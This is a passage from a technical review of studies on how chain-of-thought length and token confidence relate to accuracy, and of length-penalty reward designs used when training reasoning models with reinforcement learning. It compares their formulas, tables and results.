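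Su and colleagues also report that the shortest response was correct for over 60% of questions in every setting. This is weak evidence that shorter responses are more accurate, because a randomly chosen response from a model with 60% accuracy would be correct about as often.

Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, covered more models. They sampled 16 chains of thought per question from ten models, on 300 competition mathematics questions and 198 graduate-level science questions. To control for difficulty, they subtracted each question's mean from the length and correctness of its responses and then correlated what was left. Shorter chains were more accurate for most models on both sets. In mathematics, the correlation was most consistent at the three hardest of six levels, and on easier questions a few models did better with longer chains. (In Qwen3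 models, He and colleagues found in *To Think or Not to Think* that length mattered mainly on questions the model solved some of the time.)

Feng and colleagues then investigated why the longer chains were worse. They had another language model convert each chain into a graph of steps and mark the steps on abandoned paths. The share of abandoned steps predicted errors in all ten models, more consistently than length did. When they removed a failed path from a chain that had ended in a wrong answer and let the model continue, accuracy rose substantially. Long chains may be less accurate because they contain more failed attempts, which continue to influence the model after it has moved on.

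The relationship between length and accuracy is easier to see with more responses per question. Xia and colleagues sampled 200 per question from a fine-tuned Qwen3-14B and divided them by length into bins of equal size. Accuracy rose with length, peaked and then fell, on both easy and hard tasks. For a single question, ten bins would have 20 responses each, and the standard error of a bin's accuracy could reach 11 percentage points, so the exact position of a peak is uncertain.

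From this curve, Xia and colleagues conclude that training should bring the average length to the peak and reduce the spread around it. Aiming for the peak is right only if there is almost no spread or the curve is symmetrical. If lengths vary and accuracy falls faster below the peak than above it, the best average length is above the peak. Suppose accuracy drops by 10 points for every 1,000 tokens below the peak but by only 2 points for every 1,000 above it, and responses are equally likely to be 1,000 tokens longer or shorter than average. An average length at the peak then leaves accuracy an average of 6 points below its maximum, while an average length 1,000 tokens above the peak leaves it only 2 points below.

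### Forcing a model to think longer

All of these studies observe lengths that the model arrived at by itself. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, changed the length directly. Whenever the model tried to end its reasoning, they replaced the end marker with the word "Wait" and let it continue. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on GSM8K, the results were:

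| Average thinking tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 385 (unmodified) | 82.2% |
| 1,100 | 87.3% |
| 15,980 | 70.3% |

Three models showed the same rise and fall in accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks. Ghosal and colleagues call the early gains an illusion, arguing that further thinking spreads the model's answers over a wider range, which happens to include the right answer more often. But accuracy here is the average chance of a right answer, so a rise of 5 points is a real gain whatever its cause. So this model normally stops too early, at least on GSM8K.

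The decline is harder to interpret because, at 15,980 tokens, the model has written about 40 times its usual amount, after repeated interruptions of a kind that was rare in its training. The result shows that extreme forced length does harm, but it is weak evidence about a response that is naturally twice as long as others.

Ghosal and colleagues also sampled several final answers after each "Wait" and measured their entropy, which is low when the answers agree. On MATH-500, as thinking grew from 2,657 to 4,983 tokens, entropy rose from 0.02 to 0.12, meaning the model became less certain, yet accuracy rose by 1.5 points. Accuracy fell only with much longer thinking, as entropy continued to rise.

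### Does token confidence mostly measure length?

*Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) uses confidence to select good chains of thought. Its confidence measure is close to self-certainty, but averages the negative log-probabilities of only the most likely next tokens at each position. The paper reports that average confidence over a whole chain is higher for correct chains than for wrong ones. Its selection method, DeepConf, averages confidence over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens instead of the whole chain, and scores each chain by its lowest window.

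*Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, 2026) audited this score on 8,000 chains from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, 16 for each of 500 mathematics problems. The audit used within-question AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct chain scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong chain for the same question. Guessing gives 0.5. Chains that hit the token limit were excluded so that they could not artificially favor short chains.

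| Score | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Length (shorter is better) | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest windowed confidence | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Lowest windowed confidence, after removing the part that length predicts | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Preferring shorter chains worked at least as well as using the confidence score, and combining confidence with length gave no detectable improvement over length alone. (Stopping low-confidence chains early also did no better than sampling fewer chains.) Only questions with both right and wrong answers count here, and MATH500 had 31 of them. The 95% interval for its last figure runs from 0.37 to 0.61, so the audit can't rule out a modest effect. The adjustment also attributes everything the two measures share to length, so if hesitation makes a chain both longer and less confident, the adjustment removes that signal too.

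Part of the link with length comes from using the lowest windowed confidence in a chain. A longer chain has more windows, so this minimum tends to be lower by chance. Averaging over 2,048 tokens would nearly eliminate the effect if confidence varied independently from token to token, but it drifts slowly. Within single MATH500 chains, Mallappa found that the minimum was 0.74 lower over the first 6,144 tokens than over the first 2,048. When Mallappa shuffled the tokens' confidence values to remove the drift, the drop was only 0.15.

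Confidence rewards normally average confidence over the whole response, so this explanation doesn't apply to them directly. Among correct MATH500 chains, length had a rank correlation of −0.50 with lowest-window confidence but only −0.08 with mean confidence. On GSM8K, its correlation with mean confidence was −0.50. Once Mallappa removed the effect of length, neither measure had a detectable relation to correctness.

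On MATH500, confidence fell at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" to about 1.3 standard deviations below the chain's mean and took about 50 tokens to recover. The dip had the same shape in correct and wrong chains, though wrong chains contained somewhat more of these words (6.7 per thousand tokens, compared with 5.8 in correct chains). A reward for average confidence would therefore discourage a model from reconsidering its work, even when doing so leads to the right answer.

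### Evidence that confidence adds to length

In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) found a more favourable result for confidence measures, using three larger models and four benchmarks. They grouped responses into ten bins by length, computed the AUROC in each bin and averaged the results. This control lowered the AUROC of length from 0.686 to 0.524, close to chance. Self-certainty fell only from 0.669 to 0.625, average log-probability from 0.669 to 0.653, and DeepConf from 0.678 to 0.660.

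This doesn't contradict the audit, because Braun and colleagues compare responses of similar length to *different* questions. An easy question and a hard one can both draw 3,000-token responses, and a model may be more confident on the easy one. Confidence would then predict which questions the model gets right, but not which of its responses to a given question is right. That could help someone decide which answers to check, but GRPO requires a signal that distinguishes between responses to the same question. The perplexity data from Su and colleagues suggest a signal that distinguishes between questions. For three of their four combinations of model and benchmark, average perplexity fell steadily as questions got easier, although most values lay in the same range at every difficulty level.

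Length, too, looks more informative across questions than within them. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports AUROCs for length between 0.838 and 0.929 for eight models on MATH-500, well above the 0.715 that Mallappa found within questions. The two studies used different models, so question difficulty may not explain the whole gap. How informative confidence is depends on the model. In Braun and colleagues' length-controlled results, self-certainty scored 0.691 on Qwen3.5 but only 0.561 on Gemma 4.

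### Confidence in the answer alone

Other studies, which measure a different kind of confidence, find that it has almost no relation to length. Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, had seven models reason about multiple-choice questions. They then appended "So, the answer is" and read off the probability of the option the model chose. This measure excludes the probabilities of the reasoning tokens. The estimated effect of reasoning length on it was close to zero for most models, and its direction varied.

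This confidence predicted correctness poorly, with an AUROC across questions that ranged from 0.50 to 0.60, and all seven models were overconfident. Ozaki and colleagues looked for the cause in the wording of the reasoning by regressing confidence on the frequency of short phrases. In one model, phrases such as "looking options" went with higher confidence and "really stuck" with lower confidence. The phrases that predicted confidence only partly overlapped with those that predicted accuracy.

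To test whether the phrases cause overconfidence, they instructed the models to avoid the five strongest confidence-raising phrases. The average gap between confidence and accuracy shrank for six of the seven models and stayed the same for the other. They take this as evidence that the phrases cause overconfidence, but instructing the models to use the phrases also narrowed the gap for five of the seven. Some of the improvement may therefore come from adding any such instruction to the prompt.

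A third kind of confidence is what a model reports when asked how sure it is. On its harder tasks, *Beyond Confidence* (2026) found a rank correlation of only −0.02 between reported confidence and response length, and reported confidence still predicted correctness after controlling for length.

The studies thus differ in what they measure and what they hold fixed:

| Study | Confidence measure | Compares responses to the same question? | Link with length |
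|---|---|---|---|
| Mallappa | lowest windowed token confidence | yes | strong (−0.53 and −0.75) |
| Braun and colleagues | several averages over reasoning tokens | no | partial |
| Ozaki and colleagues | probability of the chosen option | no | near zero |
| *Beyond Confidence* | the model's own rating | no | near zero |

The first two rows are the most relevant to rewards computed from the model's whole response. Ozaki and colleagues' measure is closer to reference-answer likelihood, but it uses the option the model chose instead of the correct one. Its weak relation to correctness is therefore not evidence against a reward computed from the correct answer.

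### From correlation to training

Even when a model's shorter responses are more often correct, training that rewards brevity can raise or lower its accuracy. Suppose half of a model's responses to a question start with a good approach, take 1,000 tokens and are right 90% of the time. The other half start badly, recover, take 3,000 tokens and are right 60% of the time, so overall accuracy is 75%. From this starting point, accuracy can rise towards 90% if training makes the good start more common. If training instead makes the model stop at 1,000 tokens after a bad start, before it has recovered, accuracy could fall to 45%.

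Su and colleagues then trained their two models with a preference-learning method that favoured the shorter of two responses, whether or not it was correct. Average length fell by roughly 30% to 60%, and accuracy fluctuated without a large drop. Much of the reduction came from wrong responses, though correct ones also got 10% to 25% shorter.

In the audit, confidence has an AUROC of 0.585 on MATH500, so a wrong chain already scores higher than a correct one in about 41% of pairs. Once confidence is the reward, the model can also raise its confidence on wrong answers, so the original AUROC no longer applies.

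The within-question studies also lack data where the length penalty is strongest. Feng and colleagues and Mallappa leave out questions that a model always answers correctly, since there are no wrong responses to compare with the right ones. Under GRPO with a length penalty, only length determines the advantage on those questions. The shortest sampled response to each was long enough for a correct answer, but training keeps pushing responses below that length, where there are no samples from the original model.

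## Training experiments with length penalties

Only training runs can show how accuracy changes as a penalty shortens a model's responses. Most published runs train models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics questions that a program can grade, so they are weaker evidence about larger models and other tasks.

### The main designs

The plainest design charges for every token, whether or not the answer is right. He and colleagues use this version in *To Think or Not to Think*:

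$$R(y) = R_{\text{correct}}(y) - \frac{|y|}{L_{\max}}$$

With a limit of $L_{\max} = 6{,}144$, every 1,000 tokens reduce the reward by 0.16. A correct response of the maximum length earns 0, about as much as a wrong answer of a few tokens.

Arora and Zanette penalize only correct responses, and compare each one with the other correct responses to the same question:

$$R(y) = R_{\text{correct}}(y)\left(1 - \alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{|y| - \mu}{s}\right)\right)$$

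Here $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the correct responses' lengths, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Because $\alpha$ is below 1, a correct response always gets a higher reward than a wrong one.

A hard limit needs no coefficient. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkPrune*, cut every response off at $L$ tokens before scoring it:

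$$R(y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if a correct answer appears within the first } L \text{ tokens} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

All correct responses within the limit earn the same reward. Under GRPO, a question therefore stops providing a training signal once all its responses are correct and within the limit.

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, let the user choose the length. They add "Think for $n$ tokens" to each question, with $n$ drawn at random between 100 and 4,000 during training, and use the reward

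$$R(y) = R_{\text{correct}}(y) - \alpha\,\big|\,n - |y|\,\big|$$

with $\alpha = 0.0003$. A response that misses the target by 1,000 tokens in either direction loses 0.3. This produces a model called L1-Exact. Further training with a second reward produces L1-Max, for which the target is an upper limit:

$$R(y) = R_{\text{correct}}(y)\cdot\text{clip}\big(\alpha(n - |y|) + 0.5,\ 0,\ 1\big)$$

A correct response exactly at the target earns 0.5, a shorter one earns more and a longer one earns less.

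The reward for Kimi k1.5, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ranks responses within their group. Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient RL Training for Reasoning Models via Length-Aware Optimization*, give the formula. With $\ell_{\min}$ and $\ell_{\max}$ for the shortest and longest responses in the group, each response gets a length score

$$s_i = 0.5 - \frac{|y_i| - \ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}}$$

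The reward for a correct response is its correctness reward plus $s_i$ times a weight. The reward for a wrong response includes $s_i$ only when $s_i$ is negative, so a wrong response gets no bonus for being short but is still penalized for being long.

Other designs depend on how often the model solves the question. The adaptive length penalty (ALP) comes from *Just Enough Thinking* (2025), and Nohara and colleagues write it as

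$$R(y) = R_{\text{correct}}(y) - \beta\,|y|\,\max\!\Big(\text{acc},\ \frac{1}{G}\Big)$$

where acc is the share of the question's $G$ responses that are correct. With 16 responses, a token costs 16 times as much on a question the model always solves as on one it solves once. (Under GRPO this scaling cancels, like any penalty strength, in groups where every response is right or every response is wrong.)

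*Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-Based Reward Shaping* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) replaces a continuous length penalty with a step at a target length. Its LASER-D method also adjusts the target length as the model changes and penalizes long responses more on easy questions.

The next table applies six of these formulas to one invented group, with three correct responses and one wrong one:

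| Design | Correct, 1,000 tokens | Correct, 3,000 tokens | Correct, 5,000 tokens | Wrong, 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge per token ($L_{\max}$ = 6,144) | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.19 | −0.33 |
| Sigmoid penalty on correct responses ($\alpha$ = 0.2) | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Hard limit of 4,000 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| L1-Exact with a target of 3,000 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 | −0.30 |
| Kimi k1.5 (weight 1) | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
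| ALP ($\beta$ = 0.0001) | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.63 | −0.15 |

Only under the sigmoid penalty and the hard limit is the reward for a wrong response independent of its length. Under the other four, the model can get a higher reward for a wrong response by changing its length, which affects training stability.

### Limits and targets in practice

Hou and colleagues trained three models with a hard limit, either setting it to 2,000 tokens at once or lowering it in stages. The table gives average accuracy and length over four mathematics benchmarks:

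| Starting model | Before training | 2,000 at once | 4,000, then 3,000, then 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 56.8%, 10,355 | 56.9%, 4,650 | 57.4%, 3,574 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 65.7%, 5,914 | 61.7%, 3,429 | 63.2%, 3,370 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.6%, 8,763 | 82.7%, 4,824 | 82.4%, 4,494 |

R1-Distill lost no accuracy, but DeepScaleR and QwQ lost about 3 points with gradual tightening. Their training histories probably explain the difference. R1-Distill had been trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's responses, without reinforcement learning, so almost any kind of reinforcement learning can raise its accuracy and hide a loss from shortening. DeepScaleR is R1-Distill after reinforcement learning, and QwQ had also had some. Many papers test their penalties on R1-Distill alone, which can understate the loss from shortening.

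Tightening the limit gradually made the two small models more accurate than imposing it immediately, and they used fewer tokens. It didn't help QwQ. The gradual approach also gave the small models more rounds of training, which could account for some of the benefit. Part of the accuracy loss occurred because Hou and colleagues chose the checkpoint that gave the shortest responses while keeping accuracy on two earlier AIME contests within a tenth of the original model's.

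The limit on response length during training doesn't carry over to testing. R1-Distill finished its training under a limit of 2,000 tokens but averaged 5,631 tokens on AIME 2024 when allowed up to 32,768.

L1 follows its targets more closely. Its average length was within about 3% of the request on mathematics questions and off by 20% to 40% on other subjects. These are errors in the average, so responses that are too long offset those that are too short. L1-Exact scored about 1 point below a copy of its starting model trained with the same 4,000-token limit but no length target, and L1-Max matched that copy. At about 750 tokens per response, L1-Max averaged 46.2% on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 41.2% for L1-Exact and 41.0% for a non-reasoning Qwen model that wrote about as much. An exact target makes the model use more tokens than it needs on easy questions and may leave it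 too few for hard ones.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues report that LASER-D improved accuracy and shortened responses on five models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including a 5.3-point gain on AIME 2024 with 64% fewer tokens. *DLER* tested two released checkpoints of a close variant. On AIME 2024, the 1.5-billion-parameter checkpoint used about half as many tokens as its starting model and gained 0.8 points. The 7-billion-parameter checkpoint used 57% fewer tokens than its starting model and lost 0.2 points.

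### Sweeps over penalty strength

Arora and Zanette trained the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill models with $\alpha$ set to 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. Each run took 100 steps and about 20 hours. Higher values of $\alpha$ gave shorter responses and lower accuracy on the training questions. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the larger model's responses on the MATH benchmark fell from about 4,000 to 2,800 tokens, and its accuracy fell by 1 point. At $\alpha = 0.2$, its responses on AIME 2024 fell from about 14,000 to 9,000 tokens, and its accuracy fell by 2 points, a difference well within the noise on a 30-question test.

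Responses on MATH and AIME also got shorter with no length penalty ($\alpha = 0$). Arora and Zanette suspect this happened because the models had never had reinforcement learning, or because the training questions were too easy. The run at $\alpha = 0$ is therefore a better baseline than the original model. Compared with that run, training at $\alpha = 0.2$ used 77% fewer tokens on GSM8K but only 22% fewer on AIME 2024, so most of the saving was on easy questions.

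At $\alpha = 0.4$ the smaller model's responses shrank quickly and its accuracy dropped further than in the other runs, perhaps because the model had no time to adapt. The result was similar when Arora and Zanette divided the advantages by the group's standard deviation, which GRPO does but their algorithm does not. Two simpler methods, fine-tuning on the shortest correct responses and training the model to prefer them over the longest, gave worse results than cutting off the original model's responses at a limit.

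In a broader sweep, Nohara and colleagues trained R1-Distill-1.5B with Arora and Zanette's reward, with ALP and with DRPO, a method that gives shorter correct responses more weight but never discourages a correct response. They also trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B-Base with ALP. For R1-Distill, accuracy peaked at a middle length on all four mathematics benchmarks, and the three penalties gave similar curves. Accuracy also peaked at a middle length on two programming benchmarks, where they tested only ALP.

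The most striking result is for Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024. The model scored 19.5% with over 12,000 tokens per response without a penalty, and 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens in the best ALP run. The gap is only one and a half questions out of 30, and the comparison favours the penalty because it uses the best of several penalized runs but only one run without a penalty. On AIME 2025, the same model's accuracy rose with length over the whole range, from 13.3% to 21.5%. Qwen3-1.7B did at least as well without a penalty as in its best ALP run. The evidence for a peak in accuracy is therefore much stronger for R1-Distill than for the two Qwen models.

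The decline at long lengths may be due to the test limit cutting off more responses. Nohara and colleagues raised the limit from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens, and the peak remained. This rules out a slightly low limit as the cause, but some of the decline could still come from responses that never finish, because most responses that exceeded the first limit also exceeded the second.

### Mode accuracy

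To explain the peak, Nohara and colleagues compared ordinary accuracy with mode accuracy, the share of questions on which the model's most frequent answer is right. Mode accuracy kept rising with length even where ordinary accuracy had levelled off or begun to fall.

A model with longer responses can have higher mode accuracy but lower ordinary accuracy than a model with shorter ones. Suppose the most frequent answer from the model with shorter responses is right on 60% of questions. It gives that answer 90% of the time on those questions and never gives the right answer on the rest, so its ordinary accuracy is 54%. The other model's most frequent answer is right on 70% of questions, but it gives that answer only 75% of the time on those questions and also never gives the right answer on the rest. Its mode accuracy is 10 points higher, but its ordinary accuracy is 52.5%.

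Nohara and colleagues measured the scatter directly, as the average share of responses that differ from the most frequent answer. In Qwen3-4B-Base, this share rose steadily with length. In the other two models, it was lowest near the length with the best accuracy and higher at shorter and longer lengths. The most frequent answer was wrong more often in the models with short responses. In the models with long responses, it was right more often than at any other length, but more individual responses differed from it.

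This explanation nearly restates the result. If the most frequent answer is right more often while a single response is right less often, the responses are almost bound to be more scattered, and it is still unknown why training for longer responses scatters them. The difference between single-response and majority accuracy still affects which model to choose. The middle length is the better choice for someone who takes one response per question, but someone who samples many responses and takes the majority answer may get better results from a model with longer ones, using much more compute.

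### Is the optimizer to blame?

Accuracy can also fall because the training algorithm handles a length penalty badly, which *DLER* argues is the main cause. It uses the simplest penalty, a hard limit of 4,000 tokens, and changes GRPO in three ways.

GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives rare successes larger advantages. If one response in 16 is correct and fits the limit, its advantage is 3.87. A tight limit makes such groups common, and which response succeeds is partly luck. *DLER* divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead. If the batch's standard deviation is 0.4, the same response has an advantage of about 2.3. In training runs on the 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill, this change raised accuracy on AIME 2024 by about 3 points at the same length.

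The recipe also raises the upper clipping threshold, so one update can raise a token's probability further. Only about 1% of tokens were clipped, but many of them were words like "Wait" and "Alternatively" that a model uses to start a new line of reasoning. If training can't make these words more likely, the model tries fewer approaches.

Finally, *DLER* discards questions whose 16 responses all earn the same reward and draws others. At the start of training, all 16 responses earned zero reward on nearly half the questions, mostly because they all ran past the length limit. Later, the model solved close to 40% of the questions every time. Without this filter, responses settled at about 2,000 tokens, half the limit, while with it they grew back towards the limit after the initial drop. The paper attributes the shorter responses to the easy questions, but it isn't clear how those questions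 could have this effect, since their responses should have zero advantage.

With all three changes, the 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy over five benchmarks rose from 68.0% to 69.7%, while mean length fell from 7,747 to 2,405 tokens. Much of the reduction came from wrong responses, which fell from 736 reasoning steps to 131 on AIME 2024, while correct responses fell from 245 to 108.

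The paper then kept this recipe but used other penalties, including those of L1-Max and LASER. The resulting models lay along a single frontier of accuracy against length, so the choice of penalty determined the balance between the two but didn't improve the tradeoff. Training with the hard limit also took the least compute, because generation stops at the limit.

*ThinkPrune* and *DLER* both trained R1-Distill-1.5B with a hard limit of 4,000 tokens. On AIME 2024, the *ThinkPrune* model scored 29.0% with 8,301 tokens, and the *DLER* model scored 34.4% with 3,551. The penalty was the same, so something else in the training made the difference. It could be the optimizer, or it could be the amount of training data, since *DLER* used about 40,000 questions and *ThinkPrune* used 2,470.

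It is harder to tell whether a well-optimized hard limit lowers accuracy, because *DLER* compares its models with the starting models, not with models trained by the same recipe without a limit. When it applied a similar recipe to Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, a stronger model, response length fell by 55% and average accuracy held steady, but the score on AIME 2024 dropped from 66.4% to 63.5%. The paper attributes the drop to the quality of public training data. *DLER* recovered the lost accuracy by adding only the largest quarter of the parameter changes, scaled down by 30%, to the original model. The merged model's responses were 46% shorter than the original's.

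### Which questions are sensitive to length

Penalties that depend on difficulty assume that hard questions need long responses and easy ones don't. To test this, He and colleagues sampled 64 responses per question from Qwen3 models. Length made a clear difference to accuracy only on questions that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. On those, accuracy peaked near or slightly below the mean length of correct responses.

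Part of this pattern results from how the questions were grouped. Accuracy can't vary with length on questions that a model always solves, and these made up 72% to 94% of the easy group. Accuracy on the hard group also had little room to vary.

He and colleagues then trained three Qwen3 models with the per-token penalty. On questions that the original models had solved between a quarter and half of the time, the trained models' responses were shorter and often more accurate than the originals'. However, reinforcement learning without the penalty could have produced some of this gain.

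Later in training, the models behaved differently. Qwen3-1.7B's responses collapsed in length after about 35 steps, and its accuracy fell. Qwen3-8B stayed stable, with a slight rise in length near the end. Qwen3-4B's mean response length fell and then rose, although the reward still favoured short responses. Its correct responses kept getting shorter, but its wrong ones got longer, and more and more responses contained no readable answer. Accuracy hardly changed among the responses that had a readable answer.

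He and colleagues suspect that continued compression damaged the model's ability to complete a solution, causing it to produce incoherent text on some questions. GRPO's division by response length may have contributed, since it weakens the training signal against each token of a long wrong response.

Their remedy, CARE, lets the sampled responses decide the direction of the length term. It sorts the 16 responses to a question by length and compares the accuracy of the shorter eight with that of the longer eight. The reward is

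$$R(y) = R_{\text{correct}}(y) + d\,\frac{|y|}{L_{\max}}$$

where $d$ is −1 if the shorter half is more accurate, +1 if the longer half is, and 0 if they tie. When all the responses are correct or all are wrong, the halves tie, so CARE exerts no length pressure on those questions.

The table compares average accuracy and length on four mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | Before training | GRPO, correctness only | ALP | CARE |
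|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 40.1%, 11,586 | 41.2%, 9,049 | 42.3%, 9,862 | 43.8%, 8,154 |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.7%, 11,078 | 54.8%, 7,767 | 54.9%, 7,389 | 57.4%, 6,907 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.9%, 11,200 | 58.6%, 8,371 | 58.8%, 8,292 | 59.6%, 7,707 |

CARE produced the most accurate and the shortest responses for all three models. But for Qwen3-4B, training on correctness alone gave about four fifths of the reduction in length. All the runs cut training responses off at 6,144 tokens, which acts as a hard limit on length even when the reward has no length term.

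The direction $d$ is also noisy. If a model solves a question half the time and length makes no difference, the two halves of its responses will still differ in accuracy about 80% of the time by chance. He and colleagues recomputed the direction from eight of the 16 responses. When the original direction wasn't zero, the new one matched it about three quarters of the time. Random directions should roughly cancel over many updates, so the noise may do little harm, but it makes the signal less selective than it appears from the formula.

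### Collapse and wrong answers

*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied collapse by training Qwen3-1.7B for 1,200 steps with different rewards. In one run, the reward was correctness minus 0.3 times the fraction of the 8,192-token limit that the response used. After 400 steps, accuracy on MATH-500 had fallen only from 88.8% to 86.8%, while response length had fallen from 5,553 to 3,279 tokens. By step 1,200, accuracy was down to 68.0% and length to 561 tokens, so short training runs can miss a collapse.

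This reward always ranks a correct response above a wrong one, since a correct response earns at least 0.7 and a wrong one at most 0. The problem more likely starts on questions the model always solves, where the penalty strength cancels out. As responses get shorter, the model begins to fail on harder questions, and the penalty strength also cancels out in groups where every response is wrong.

Lee and colleagues attribute training collapse mostly to length terms for wrong responses. All eight of their runs with a continuous term of this kind collapsed, compared with one of six that applied it only to correct responses or used no such term. A coefficient of 0.01 on wrong responses was enough to cause collapse. These runs are less clear evidence for the mechanism than they appear, because the formula printed for those that vary this coefficient gives *longer* wrong responses a higher reward,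 the opposite of the penalty in the paper's analysis. The run with a plain length penalty doesn't have this problem.

With 16 responses, no standardized advantage can exceed 3.87 in size, which contradicts the analysis's further claim that advantages grow without bound as the lengths in a group converge.

Other experiments suggest that the direction in which a reward pushes length matters more than whether it applies to wrong responses. L1-Exact's reward also depends on the length of wrong responses, but training didn't collapse in 700 steps. The reward penalizes responses that are too short as well as too long, so at some point shortening them further no longer raises the reward. Qwen3-8B also stayed stable under He and colleagues' per-token penalty, although that training run was much shorter.

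Leaving wrong responses out entirely may make responses longer. Nohara and colleagues tried to reproduce group filtered policy optimization, which trains only on the shortest responses in each group. They kept the eight shortest of 16, and responses got longer. They suspect that the filter removed the long wrong responses that training would otherwise have discouraged. The method appeared to work early in training only because their logs recorded the average length after filtering.

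### Over-compression

Even when the penalty applies only to correct responses, training can shorten responses so much that accuracy suffers. Lee and colleagues trained with such a reward using two random seeds. One run ended at 84.4% accuracy on MATH-500 with 2,255 tokens, and the other collapsed to 59.6% with 591 tokens.

Their remedy, ACOER, adds two controls to the correct-only reward. It measures length against a budget that follows the recent average of correct responses, at 85% of that average, and never drops below 512 tokens. It also adjusts the weight of the length bonus. The weight grows by 2% at a time while accuracy holds and shrinks by 5% at a time if accuracy has fallen by 2 points or more over the last 100 steps. (As printed, the bonus formula is undefined for responses more than about 2% longer than the recent average, so the actual code presumably clips it.)

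ACOER reached 88.4% accuracy on MATH-500 with 2,134 tokens, while training on correctness alone reached 88.8% with 4,091. ACOER reduced token use most on the easiest questions, by 79%. On the hardest questions, it reduced token use by 53%, and accuracy fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. The tables give one ACOER run. Because the simpler correct-only reward also avoided collapse in one of two runs, a single stable run isn't much evidence that the controls prevent it.

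### Penalties that start too early

A length penalty can also stop a model from learning to reason. Moonshot applied Kimi k1.5's length reward only late in training. Yuan and colleagues tested applying it from the start, using a 7-billion-parameter base model and logic puzzles. They tried weights from 0.01 to 1, and the responses quickly became very short.

At the start of training, a base model gets most puzzles wrong, so many groups contain only wrong responses. For four wrong responses of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens, Kimi's reward with GRPO's normalization gives advantages of 0.82, 0.82, 0 and −1.63 at any weight. If the runs normalized rewards this way, that would explain why even a weight of 0.01 failed. Yuan and colleagues also found that, with a weight of 0.1, responses became less varied in wording, syntax and meaning.

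Their remedy has three conditions. The length reward applies only to correct responses. Responses within a tolerance (200 tokens for the puzzles) of the shortest correct one all get the full bonus. And the length reward switches off whenever the batch's accuracy falls more than a set margin below its best so far. The published version of the paper, *Shorten After You're Right* (2026), calls this a lazy length penalty. The results on the puzzles were:

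| Reward | Accuracy | Tokens at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 79% | 2,632 |
| Kimi k1.5's length reward from the start | 9% | 33 |
| Arora and Zanette's reward | 68% | 843 |
| Hard limit | 76% | 793 |
| Lazy length penalty | 93% | 535 |

Averaged over the run, responses were 40% shorter than with a correctness reward alone, which also reduces the compute needed for training. The 14-point gain in accuracy didn't recur in three mathematics set-ups, where the lazy penalty changed average accuracy by between −0.1 and +1.7 points. It still did better there than the other length rewards, though Yuan and colleagues report only one setting for each of those rewards. On the largest of the three set-ups, the hard limit came within about 2 points of the lazy penalty's accuracy at a similar response length.

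The *ThinkPrune* results also favour learning first and shortening responses later. Shortening the responses of DeepScaleR, which had already been trained with reinforcement learning, gave 63.2% accuracy with 3,370 tokens, while shortening those of R1-Distill directly gave 57.4% with 3,574.

Other methods use different conditions for turning on the length penalty. *AALC* (2025) applies it only once accuracy on a validation set reaches a target. *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning* (2025) checks each question separately and uses only the correctness reward when too few responses in the group are correct. On AMC 2023, a mathematics competition, its model reached about 94% accuracy with roughly 5,000 tokens, while GRPO with an ordinary length penalty needed about 7,000.

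### Open-ended tasks

Writing and advice tasks have no answer key, so a learned judge scores each response on a continuous scale. The scores within a group are often close together, so a small length term can make training discourage a better-than-average response. In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with an existing method that multiplies the score by a length factor. The method reversed the sign of 11.7% of advantages under continuous scores, but only 0.3% when they converted the same scores to pass or fail. Their alternative computes advantages from quality alone, then adds a bonus to above-average responses that are short relative to the other above-average responses in the group, so no sign can change. On Qwen3-4B and the 30-billion-parameter GLM-4.7-Flash, it cut length by about 32% relative to training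 on quality alone and kept 102% and 98% of the quality gain from that training. The multiplying method kept 76% and 70% at similar lengths. GPT-4.1 judged quality on some of the tests, so these figures depend partly on how length affects its ratings.

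## Training experiments with perplexity and reference-answer likelihood

Unlike length penalties, rewards based on perplexity or answer likelihood credit different pieces of text differently. Some of them shorten responses without counting tokens.

### How self-aligned reward scores specific and generic text

Han and colleagues train with the reward $R_{\text{correct}} + \alpha R_{\text{SA}}$, where the self-aligned part $R_{\text{SA}}$ is the relative drop in a response's perplexity when the question is in view. Apart from the clipping, $R_{\text{SA}}$ has an equivalent form that shows the contribution of each token:

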